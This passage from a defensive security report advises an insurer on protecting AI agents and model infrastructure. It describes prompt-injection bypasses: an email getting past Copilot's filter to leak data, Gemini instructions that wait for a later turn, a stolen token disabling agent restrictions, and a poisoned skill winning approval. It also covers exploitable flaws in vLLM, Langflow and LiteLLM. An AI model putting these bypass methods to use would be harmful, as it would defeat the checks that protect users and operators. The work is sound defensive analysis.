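| Single-user permissions | An agent acting for one customer reaches only that customer's data | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access control for stored models | Only named staff can replace a model file | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
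| Logging, memory hardening, segmentation (each) | Records of what the agent did; checks on what it remembers; separate parts for reading and acting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Guardrails come first with all three weights, followed by the untrusted-data rule and tool permissions. A heavier weight for realized techniques mainly moves access control for stored models up, from second-last to fifth. If only realized techniques count, five mitigations tie because each covers exactly one. A manager who insists on evidence from real attacks alone would have almost no basis for choosing between those five.

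Delays in the catalogue can also change the ranking. By July 2026, ATLAS graded prompt injection as a whole as realized, which would add a point each to guardrails and the untrusted-data rule and move that rule ahead of tool permissions. The team should recalculate with current grades before it spends money, and raise a grade itself if it has good evidence of an attack ATLAS has not recorded.

### What to buy first

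The score assumes that a mitigation works equally well against everything it covers, which is untrue of guardrails. A filter classifies text as malicious or harmless, and attackers can reword malicious text until the filter misclassifies it. In a demonstration known as EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security got an email past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and made its Copilot assistant leak company data. If Pellworth halves the guardrails' score to allow for this, it falls from 6 points to 3. Halving is another guess, but it changes the order more than any of the maturity weights did.

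The untrusted-data rule and tool permissions then tie for first place with 5 points each. The only technique they both cover is the destruction of data, so together they account for 9 of the 14 points at stake at Pellworth (11 techniques, three of which count double). Pellworth should buy or build these two first.

The third purchase should be human approval for bank account changes. It scores only 4, but the score counts techniques rather than money, and a redirected claim payment is the loss Pellworth has most reason to fear. Limiting approval to these changes keeps requests few enough for staff to read each one properly. Guardrails come next, or sooner if a model provider includes them in the price.

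Researchers have found ways round versions of all three, so the specification matters as much as the purchase:

- **Untrusted-data rule.** Google's Gemini assistant blocked sensitive tools during the turn of conversation in which outside text arrived. A researcher planted instructions that waited for the next turn. Pellworth's rule must therefore last for as long as the stranger's text, or any note the agent made from it, can influence the agent.
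- **Tool permissions.** In the one-click attack, the stolen token could switch off OpenClaw's restrictions. The credential that Pellworth's agent uses for its work must not be able to change the agent's own limits.
- **Human approval.** The poisoned skill used a familiar-looking address to win approval. Pellworth's staff need to see the old account number, the new one and the email behind the request, and should confirm the change by calling the customer on a number already on file.

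Three techniques had no mitigation in February. Only one of them, changing the agent's configuration, applies at Pellworth, but it is among the most common in MITRE's investigation. Based on the cases, the team can make the settings files read-only for the agent's account, raise an alarm whenever they change, and keep a clean copy to restore. MITRE also names tool invocation as one of the most common techniques but gives it no row in the table, so a team that copies the table will miss it. The team should therefore compare its list with the current ATLAS release and with the AI techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026.

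Filling every row would still not make Pellworth safe, because one technique can take many forms and a defence may stop only a few of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describes how to measure this for detection, based on how many forms of a technique a defence detects and how well. Pellworth has no such measurements for its agent, so it will have to test.

### Testing a defence

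MITRE has started building tests that other organisations can reuse. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from scripts, and lets the tester choose which model to attack. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and use new plugins to connect it to Caldera, its platform for imitating attackers automatically.

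Pellworth shouldn't wait for the plugins. An earlier Caldera plugin for AI systems, Arsenal, appeared in March 2023, and its code had not changed since that August when Ecosyste.ms listed it in late 2024. As an alternative, *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated tests of one ATLAS mitigation during development, so that developers can find a weak defence before customers use the system.

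A test with an ATLAS label is not necessarily relevant. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS*, the manual for a testing tool, groups the tool's tests by ATLAS tactic. The tests under "resource development" check whether a model refuses to help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and indiscriminate weapons. Pellworth's chatbot could pass all of these tests, and the company's agent could still send a claim payment to a thief.

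To test the agent, the team needs a copy of the system with the same model, instructions and tools, but with invented customers and no connection to real payments. A tester sends it the email with the hidden instruction, and the test fails if the account number in the database changes without approval. The agent's reply doesn't count, because a model can write a refusal after making the change, or announce a change it never made. The team should also record whether an alarm went off, because if nobody notices a blocked attack, the attacker has time to try another.

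The tester needs two comparisons to interpret the result. The tester first sends the email with the defence switched off, to check that the attack works without it. The tester then sends ordinary requests with the defence switched on and counts how many it blocks, because a rule that stops every honest customer from updating an address will soon be removed, even if it also stops attackers.

### How many trials are enough

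The same model can respond differently to the same email, so one successful defence is weak evidence. Suppose the defence fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the team needs enough clean runs to make that probability 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

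For a failure rate of 1%, this gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 runs without a failure. For small rates, 3/p is a good approximation. The last column below shows how many runs the team needs if it decides in advance to tolerate one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
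| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Ten runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. The team also needs to set the number of runs and the permitted failures before it starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it repeats the test until it gets a clean set.

Each run should start with a new conversation and a restored database, or an early run may affect later ones. The result applies only to the email that the team tested. An attacker will try other wordings, so the team should test, say, ten different emails 299 times each and report the worst result. A script can do these 2,990 runs overnight if the model is fast enough, but they still don't cover wordings that nobody at Pellworth has thought of.

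A low failure rate may still be too high, because attackers can send many emails almost for free. If the true rate is 1%, someone who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. At 0.1%, the chance is still 26%.

This is a strong argument for controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. If the database blocks any change to a bank account that a staff member hasn't approved, the payment will still go to the right person even if every email fools the model. The team can then look for ways round the rule, such as a second tool that writes to the same record or a forged approval, instead of sending the same email thousands of times.

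Test results go out of date when a provider updates the model or a developer gives the agent a new tool. Pellworth could run each email 59 times after a small change and 299 times after a new model. If a new tool opens web pages, drive-by compromise and malicious links apply again, so the team also has to recalculate the scores.

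## Flaws in model-serving software

Sending hostile emails to Pellworth's agent tests how the model behaves. An attacker can also target the program that runs the model. If Pellworth's model servers run vLLM, a widely used open-source program, a flaw in it could let an outsider run commands on those machines, however well the model resists hidden instructions.

### What a model server does

The server first loads a model, often from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish one. A model's repository holds its weights (the numbers it learned in training), a configuration file that describes its structure, and sometimes Python code for building it. The server reads the configuration, runs any code it needs and unpacks the weights into memory. If the model is too large for one machine, the server divides it among several, which then exchange messages.

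When a request arrives, the server checks the sender's key if the owner has set one. It then downloads and decodes any image or video, runs the model and returns the answer. Attackers have found a way in at each of these steps.

| Step | Why it is risky | Example in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding images and video | The formats are complicated, and a stranger chooses the file | CVE-2026-22778 |
| Loading code shipped with a model | The code runs with the server's own permissions | CVE-2026-22807 |
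| Unpacking serialised data | Some formats can carry commands as well as data | CVE-2025-62164 |
| Passing messages between machines | Each machine trusts what the others send | CVE-2025-47277 |
| Checking who sent a request | The check is off by default | An authentication bypass fixed in version 0.22.0 |

Serialising means turning a data structure into a string of bytes so that a program can store or send it. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the data, so opening a pickle file from an untrusted source is as risky as running a program from one.

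CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how a server unpacks data from its users, in a feature that accepts prompts already converted into numbers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, says the flaw can cause a crash and potentially remote code execution. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1. The first fix only switched the feature off by default, and GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) notes that anyone who switched it back on could still suffer the crash.

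Messages between machines caused similar problems. In CVE-2025-47277, vLLM unpacked pickled messages that arrived through a connection meant only for its own cluster. The fix restricts that connection to the private network interface, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026). Three parties reported the flaw independently, so an attacker could probably have found it too. An attacker who already controls the primary machine can use another flaw, CVE-2025-30165, to take over the rest of the cluster, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026).

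Plain text can also crash or hang a worker, one of the processes that run the model. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44222* describes a flaw in versions 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0, where text that spelled out the server's own internal markers for images could crash a worker. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks such flaws, reports that before version 0.24.0, a single request with a hostile search pattern could make a worker hang indefinitely.

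A new vLLM installation has no login. The owner can require a key, but from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a flaw in how vLLM's web components trusted each other let an attacker use the server without it. NixOS's *vLLM* scores the flaw 9.1.

### An error message and a video decoder

CVE-2026-22778 became public on 2 February 2026. It combines two flaws, and an attacker needed both for a reliable attack.

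The first flaw leaked a memory address. Operating systems place a running program's data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt some of it does not know which location to target. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library produced an error message that contained an address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leak cut the number of locations an attacker had to try from about 4 billion to about eight.

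The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a third-party video decoder bundled with OpenCV, the image-processing library that vLLM uses to handle videos. FFmpeg mishandled the JPEG 2000 format, so a crafted video could make it write more data into an area of memory than the area could hold. With the leaked address, an attacker could use this overflow to run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies the decoder flaw as CVE-2025-9951. Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, offers no workaround that meets its own standards, so owners have to upgrade.

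OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) lists versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected and gives a CVSS score of 9.8. The score is high because the attack works over a network and needs no login or action by the victim. Requiring a key didn't prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key.

Servers that did not offer a video model were never exposed. Pellworth's chatbot answers typed questions, so a server running only its text model would have been safe even on version 0.14.0. A second server where customers upload videos of storm damage would have been exposed on that version.

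OX Security shows from the changed code that the fix removes memory addresses from error messages. This breaks the attack chain but does not repair the decoder, so the team should also check which version of FFmpeg its copy of OpenCV contains. The clean-up of error messages was also incomplete, as NixOS reports that until version 0.26.0, malformed requests could still produce messages that disclosed a username and file paths. These details don't give an attacker control, but they help in planning further attacks.

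There is little sign that anyone has exploited CVE-2026-22778. In its 3 February assessment, included in MITRE's record, CISA found no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Orca Security, which sells cloud security tools, also found no publicly confirmed exploitation, but noted that a detailed technical write-up was available. Nobody appears to have confirmed an attack since. This is only mildly reassuring, because an owner might mistake a failed attempt for an ordinary crash. If Pellworth ran an affected video server, it should search the old logs for invalid-image errors followed by video requests, and for programs the server had no reason to start.

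The Python community's database published its entry on 29 June, almost five months after the flaw became public, so a team that relied on that entry alone would have left its server vulnerable all spring.

### A setting that kept failing

vLLM has a setting called `trust_remote_code`. An owner who sets it to false is telling the server not to run code from a model's repository. Between December 2025 and May 2026, public records described three flaws that let such code run anyway. A fourth flaw, published in June, defeated a different check on what a model could load.

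| CVE | Where the protection failed | Affected vLLM versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Reading a model's configuration | Before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | Finding the model's code at start-up | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944, also recorded as CVE-2026-27893 | Two files that support particular models | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Loading one component, in optimised Python only | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |

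Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* describes the first case, in which an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a second, malicious one. vLLM fetched and ran the second repository's code without checking the setting. A reviewer who read every file in the first repository would have found no malicious code. The flaw was in a common routine for loading models, so it could also affect developers' own machines and automated build systems. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* dates the record to 1 December 2025.

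The fix covered the routine that reads configurations but missed another that looks up the model's code as the server starts, which also did not check the setting. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), the attacker's code ran before the server handled its first request, so a login or a firewall against incoming requests would not have stopped it.

Version 0.14.0 closed that route. But the files that support two families of models, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, had the value "true" hardcoded, which overrode the owner's choice. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), both earlier fixes were present and working, but these files used different code paths.

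The two records for this third flaw are inconsistent. CVE-2026-27893, published on 27 March 2026, gives the full range of affected versions. CVE-2026-4944 followed on 28 May. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same two files but only version 0.14.1. It also classifies the flaw as path traversal, which normally means tricking a program into opening files outside a permitted folder. A team that read only the May record could wrongly conclude that version 0.17.1 was safe.

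Version 0.14.1 is also the release that fixed the video flaw. A team that followed Orca's advice in February and upgraded to it was right to upgrade, but its server still had the third flaw. Fixing one known problem did not mean the team could treat the server as secure from then on.

These fixes failed because vLLM applied the setting separately in each place that loads code, and each patch corrected only the place someone had reported. A more durable design would send all loading through one routine that refuses code unless the owner has allowed it. Pellworth can't redesign vLLM, but it can control which models reach the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends loading only trusted models and restricting access to untrusted repositories. This helps no matter which routine has the next flaw.

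CVE-2026-41523 is a flaw in vLLM caused by relying on a security check that Python can remove. A model's configuration can name an activation function, a small mathematical step inside the model, and vLLM used an `assert` statement to check that the name came from an approved library. An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false. Developers use these statements mainly to catch their own mistakes, and Python removes them all in optimised mode. Without the check, a malicious configuration could make vLLM load and run code from outside the approved library.

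According to Corgea's *vLLM*, an attack works only if the victim loads the malicious model, Python is running in optimised mode, and the model is a cross-encoder, which compares two pieces of text. Pellworth might use one to rank passages from its document store. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* lists every version before 0.22.0 as affected, along with several Red Hat products.

Common code-checking tools already warn against using `assert` for security, and the same mistake caused a published flaw in other software in 2017. The function that the missing check was meant to protect does not validate its input, and vLLM called it from about 20 places. Any of those calls could introduce another flaw if a developer passes it unchecked text from a model's configuration.

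All four loading flaws require somebody to load a malicious model, which is why the first three score about 8.8 rather than 9.8. The risk therefore depends on how often a company loads new models and where it gets them. An insurer that installs two models a year from well-known developers has little exposure, far less than a data science team that tries a new model every week.

Some of those models will be dangerous. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a scanner that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that code on GitHub refers to 3,757 (about 22%) of 16,977 models that researchers had flagged as vulnerable. These references show that flagged models spread beyond the site that hosts them, though they don't prove that anyone ran the models or suffered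 an attack.

### The same flaw in other servers

Switching from vLLM to another server might not help, because developers copy code between projects. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes one unsafe pattern that appeared in six projects. Each used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to receive data over a network without checking who had sent it, then unpacked the data with pickle. Anyone who could reach the connection could run commands on the machine.

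| Software | Flaw | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, from Meta | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, which holds only data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM, from NVIDIA | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender of each message in May 2025 |
| Max Server, from Modular | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data format, msgpack, in June 2025 |
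| SGLang | No CVE given | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | No CVE given | Had not fixed it |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Max Server then borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's software, where Oligo first found the pattern. But Oligo gives no evidence that vLLM's developers took the code from Meta, and they may have made the same mistake independently.

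The fixes differ in strength. Replacing pickle removes the problem, because the new formats cannot carry commands. NVIDIA's check blocks outsiders by using a secret shared by the machines to confirm who sent a message, but an attacker who steals the secret from one machine could probably still send commands to the others. vLLM's change would not have protected an owner who deliberately kept the old engine.

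The SGLang flaw was harder for security teams to detect because it had no CVE when Oligo published its findings in November 2025. A scanner that matches software against CVEs would not have reported it. Anyone running SGLang would need to check how the current version handles network messages.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. Other kinds of software use ZeroMQ too, and an open connection isn't necessarily vulnerable, so the number of servers at risk is unknown. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks.

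Related software can have the same flaw even when no code was copied. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, examined a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for training models. A user could enter the location of a model add-on, and the tool would unpack the file without checking that it was safe. ms-swift, another training tool, had the same flaw, but it put the location in a command that started the program that unpacked the file, so a scanner looking for LLaMA-Factory's code would have missed it.

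Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system of AI agents, to find such variants. Given eight known flaws and 20 projects to search, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. The LLaMA-Factory flaw led it to similar problems in BentoML, a model-serving program. But InfraScope missed 45 other flaws that the researchers knew about from comparing several tools, so a project could still have flaws even if InfraScope found none. Attackers can run the same kind of search, and every advisory about one server gives them an idea of what to look for in the others.

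### What the counts show

AI software has weaknesses other than pickle, though stories about pickle can make it seem like the main one. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) counted the types of weakness in 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the ten most common.

| Type of weakness | Advisories |
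|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialisation, including pickle | 22 |
| Command injection, general | 22 |
| Command injection, operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (hostile code in a web page) | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |
| Slow search patterns | 14 |
| Allocating resources without limits | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 11 |
| SQL injection (hostile database commands) | 11 |

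Unsafe deserialisation appears in about 7% of the advisories. The other weaknesses on the list would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary websites, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. This helps Pellworth, because existing scanners and code reviewers already check for these weaknesses.

The figures cover more than model servers. Shifat and colleagues selected advisories by keyword, and 35 of the 295 concern packages whose function is unrelated to language models. The standard weakness types also don't record how an attacker reaches the flaw. They omit prompt injection, for example, which was involved in 18% of the 100 advisories that the researchers classified by risks specific to language models.

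Dong and colleagues counted flaws that recur across projects, among 232 flaws with enough published detail. The most common recurring flaw let a request exhaust a server's resources, with 16 cases in four projects. Access-control bypasses followed, with 13 cases, also in four projects. Servers that fetched any address an attacker gave them accounted for 11 cases in seven projects, and unsafe unpacking of models accounted for nine cases in five projects.

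Neither count measures harm, since one flaw that gives an attacker control of a server may matter more than 16 that crash one. The counts also don't show which projects are safest. Dong and colleagues surveyed 688 projects, but all 251 public flaws in their data came from 18 of them. The other 670 may have no public flaws in the data because researchers paid them less attention.

### Settings that remove whole groups of flaws

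Patching fixes flaws one at a time, after someone has found them. Some configuration choices make a whole group of flaws unreachable, including ones nobody has reported yet, but each choice has a drawback.

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a text-only model | Attacks through image and video decoders | Customers can't send photos or videos |
| Load models only from an internal store | Code fetched from strangers' repositories | Staff must copy and check each model, so new ones arrive later |
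| Accept weights only in the safetensors format | Commands hidden in pickled weights | Many models need conversion or are unavailable |
| Keep cluster messages on a private network | Outsiders sending messages to the machines | Network work; no protection once one machine falls |
| Let only the gateway reach the servers | Anonymous requests from the internet | Staff lose direct access, and a gateway failure stops every model |
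| Switch off unused features | Flaws in those features | Some speed or convenience |
| Run Python in its normal mode | Checks that disappear in optimised mode | Probably a little speed |

The first choice works best if the model accepts only text. vLLM also has a setting that bans images and video on a model that could otherwise handle them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) recommends this setting against a different flaw, CVE-2025-62372, which let a request crash the server, but acknowledges that using it defeats the purpose of having such a model. The advisory for the video flaw doesn't indicate that the setting would have stopped that attack, so Pellworth shouldn't use it as a substitute for upgrading.

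An internal store is effective only if Pellworth also blocks the servers' access to outside repositories. In CVE-2025-66448, a harmless repository pointed to a malicious one elsewhere, so copying the first into the store would not have helped if the server could still download the second. Pellworth should also check each model's configuration for references to other repositories before approving the model.

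Safetensors is a file format that stores only the weights and a short description of them, so unpacking it can't run code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found that only 6.6% of models use it. A company that needs only a handful of well-known models will probably be less inconvenienced than that share suggests, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle is common among the most popular models on Hugging Face too. Pellworth can convert a pickled model itself, but this requires opening the original file, which it should do on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data.

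*PickleBall* offers a less restrictive alternative. It analyses the software that a model depends on and permits only the operations that loading the model should need. In tests it blocked all the known attacks and still loaded most of the harmless models, but an attacker who studies the permitted operations may find a harmful way to combine them.

Safetensors would not have stopped attacks through any of the four loading flaws described above, because those attacks came from the model's configuration or code, not its weights. A company that bans pickle files but lets its servers download any repository is still exposed to the next flaw of that kind.

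Switching off features that nobody uses causes little disruption. One of vLLM's unsafe uses of deserialisation, CVE-2025-29783, affected only servers that used an optional system called Mooncake to share data between machines, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM*. Pellworth should list the optional features it has turned on and ask the developers to justify each one.

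Most of these choices are easy for Pellworth to make for the chatbot, which needs only text, and the company changes its models rarely enough to check each one. If the claims department later wants customers to send videos of damage, Pellworth can put the video model on a separate server with no cloud credentials and no route to the customer database. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder could then see the videos on that server, but would need another flaw to get further.

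## Flaws in agent software and gateways

Pellworth can put a video model on a server with no access to other systems, because the model only has to return an answer. It can't isolate a gateway or agent software this way, since both have to connect to other systems. The gateway needs the keys to every model, and agent software needs passwords for the databases, inboxes and cloud accounts it works with. An attacker who takes over either one will often find these keys or passwords in its settings and can use them to get into other systems, so a flaw here can do more damage than one in a model server.

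Agent software is also often designed to run code. Langflow's users build a workflow by connecting boxes on a screen, and can edit the Python code behind each box. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature", because anyone with an account can run commands on the server. The login is therefore the main protection against outsiders, and many of Langflow's worst flaws let attackers bypass it.

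### Six CVEs for one Langflow endpoint

Langflow has an endpoint that checks whether a user's code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, this endpoint accepted code from anyone. It defined the functions in that code without calling them, but Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its arguments, when it defines the function. An attacker could therefore put a command in a default value, and Langflow would run it.

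Sunkavally's company, Horizon3, reported this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, on 22 February 2025. The developers added a fix to the public code on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March, 37 days after the report. For the last 26 days, anyone following the project could read the fix, but users had no release that contained it. The release notes described the change as "auth current user on code validation". Ullrich (2025), in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, points out that they didn't mention a major vulnerability, so a team that read them had no reason to update quickly.

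The CVE appeared on 7 April, and a working exploit followed two days later. Ullrich's decoy servers received their first request to the endpoint on 10 April. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue 25 days later, on 5 May, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

The fix put the endpoint behind the login, but Langflow still ran the code. In July 2025, researchers reported another flaw there, CVE-2026-0768. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records that the organisation asked the developers for an update twice and warned them that it would publish anyway. It published on 9 January 2026, 175 days after the report, with no patch available. Its only advice was to restrict access to the product.

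The third flaw in the table, CVE-2026-105740, lets a logged-in user run commands on the server. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) links to a count of 1,423 attempts to exploit it between 19 September and mid-October. The fix was in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April.

| Flaw | Made public | Fix released | First known attempt | Gap |
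|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 10 April 2025 | 3 days after publication; 10 days after the fix |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | None confirmed; related changes on 1 September 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 232 days after publication; 3 days before the related changes |
| CVE-2026-105740 | By 15 October 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 19 September 2026 | 158 days after the fix |

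Installing patches promptly would have protected a server from the first and third flaws, but not from the second, which had no confirmed fix. Owners did have nearly eight months to take Langflow off the public internet. Holm Security describes the September changes as necessary but unverified, because Langflow never said that they closed CVE-2026-0768.

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-0768 without logging in on Langflow versions up to 1.4.2, although the endpoint had required a login since 1.3.0. The likely explanation is a setting called automatic login, which makes every visitor an administrator without asking for a password. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, although a comment in the code warns that it is only for development. IBM, which owns Langflow,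 assigned a separate CVE, CVE-2026-9198, to the combination of automatic login and the endpoint. An attacker gets an administrator's token through automatic login, then uses it to send code to the endpoint.

The setting also makes severity scores misleading. Some CVE records, such as the one for CVE-2026-105740, list a login as a requirement, but this requirement only protects a server if somebody has switched automatic login off. Pellworth should assume that an outsider can meet it on a server with the default settings.

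At least six CVEs concern this one endpoint, though some may overlap. For CVE-2026-8481, IBM reports that Langflow now only compiles submitted code instead of running it, which is enough to find syntax errors. This was the simplest fix, and if the developers had made it in March 2025, the later flaws that depended on running submitted code there would probably not have existed.

Flaws kept appearing in Langflow because other parts of it still run code. On 28 October 2026 IBM published two more critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, one of them through the list of tools that Langflow offers to other AI applications. The Hacker News reports that both affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that only 1.13.0 fixes them. Versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 both came out on 22 October, so a team that upgraded to the newest 1.12 release would still have been vulnerable. Holm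 Security's advice in September to run 1.12.0 or later was reasonable then but was out of date within two months.

Version 1.13.0 turns off automatic login by default. Before upgrading, the owner should back up the database, secret key and uploaded files, and set a password for the existing account. Anyone locked out afterwards should follow the recovery steps rather than reinstall, because reinstalling can permanently delete the workflows.

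### What the lists and the decoys add

CISA's list omits many of the Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited. At the end of October it included six, but not CVE-2026-0768 or CVE-2026-105740. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 12 that attackers had exploited by mid-August, before the attacks on those two began.

CISA's speed also varies. It listed CVE-2026-33017, which attackers used within 20 hours, eight days after publication. It took 18 days to list CVE-2026-9198, 28 to list CVE-2025-3248 and 193 to list CVE-2026-0770, which VulnCheck had listed in February as exploited. VPNCentral cites a median of five days across all the flaws that CISA lists. A listed flaw may still have no patch. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* found none on 27 July, six days after CISA added the flaw.

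VulnCheck's decoys show what attackers do after a break-in. On 20 May 2026, one attacker got into a Langflow server through CVE-2026-5027, which lets someone write files anywhere on the machine. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited 19 days later, on 8 June. In between, the attacker installed remote-access software and scheduled a script to run every hour, but did not collect the server's credentials until 30 May. An alert on new scheduled tasks would have given the owner a day and a half to act before the credentials were stolen.

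The second attacker got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after its fix, switched off the system's audit log on 10 June, and was still active on 25 June. Pellworth should therefore send copies of its logs to another machine as it writes them, because an attacker who takes over a server may stop the log kept there.

Upgrading doesn't lock out an attacker who has already copied a server's keys. CrowdSec describes a flaw in Langflow, fixed in version 1.7.1, that let anyone read the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Someone who copied that key can still forge an administrator's token after the upgrade, until the owner replaces the key. Any cloud or model keys stolen from the server also keep working until the owner replaces them.

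The number of potential targets has grown. Sunkavally counted just over 500 Langflow servers on the internet in April 2025, and The Stack reported about 7,000 in June 2026, both using Censys figures. Reiter and colleagues could confirm only hundreds as vulnerable. The Stack quotes a security executive saying that most companies don't know how many such tools they run. If a Pellworth analyst started a Langflow server for a demonstration and forgot about it, there may be no owner to read these advisories.

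### LiteLLM

Besides routing requests, LiteLLM can connect models to tools through MCP, and CVE-2026-59822 affects that function. LiteLLM accepts a made-up access token, which may let an attacker use any tools the owner has connected. If Pellworth had connected its customer database, a stranger could query it without stealing a password.

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA listed the flaw on 2 September 2026 and gave federal agencies 14 days to act. Version 1.84.0 fixes the flaw. Microsoft had described break-ins involving LiteLLM on 26 August, and the next day the security company Wiz reported 90 days of attacks on decoy AI systems, including LiteLLM. Attackers were therefore probing such gateways by about the end of May, though there is no evidence that they were using this flaw then.

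The same batch of additions to CISA's KEV catalogue included CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, a library for handling web requests. LiteLLM, Langflow and vLLM are built on Starlette. A team that searches the catalogue only for the names of its AI products would miss this flaw, even though it may affect all three.

Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, records two further LiteLLM flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited on 26 November.

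| Flaw | What goes wrong | Listed as exploited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59822 | A made-up token opens a session with the connected tools | CISA, 2 September 2026 | 7 days after Microsoft's report on LiteLLM break-ins |
| CVE-2026-136535 | A logged-in user can put a command into a tool's settings | VulnCheck, 26 November 2026 | Still not on CISA's list in early December |
| CVE-2026-37004 | LiteLLM passes unsafe text to a template engine, which fills in standard documents | VulnCheck, 26 November 2026 | Still not on CISA's list in early December |

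CVE-2026-136535 comes from the way MCP starts tools on the same machine. The settings for such a tool name a program to run, and LiteLLM ran that program without proper checks. The attacker needs an account, but a typical gateway has many, because every developer and every application that sends requests to a model has a key. Pellworth should find out which of those keys can also change tool settings, and take that permission away from all but a few administrators.

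VulnCheck's listing is reason enough to upgrade LiteLLM. However, Torres's site shows one set of fixed versions for the whole group of flaws, so the team should check LiteLLM's own advisory for each CVE before deciding a version is safe.

### A tool connector and a coding assistant

CVE-2025-6514 differs from most of these cases because the victim connects to the attacker's server, rather than the attacker connecting to the victim's. The flaw was in mcp-remote, a small program that links an AI application on a user's computer to a remote MCP server. When a connection needs a login, the server sends the address of its login page and mcp-remote opens it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed that address to the operating system without checking it, so a malicious server could send a command in its place. The security company JFrog, which published the flaw in July 2025, found that an attacker could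 run any command on Windows and had less control on macOS and Linux. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, which had a CVSS score of 9.6.

A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop this attack, because a member of staff opens the connection from inside. Pellworth's best protection is a list of approved MCP servers and a rule against adding one from a web page just because it looks useful.

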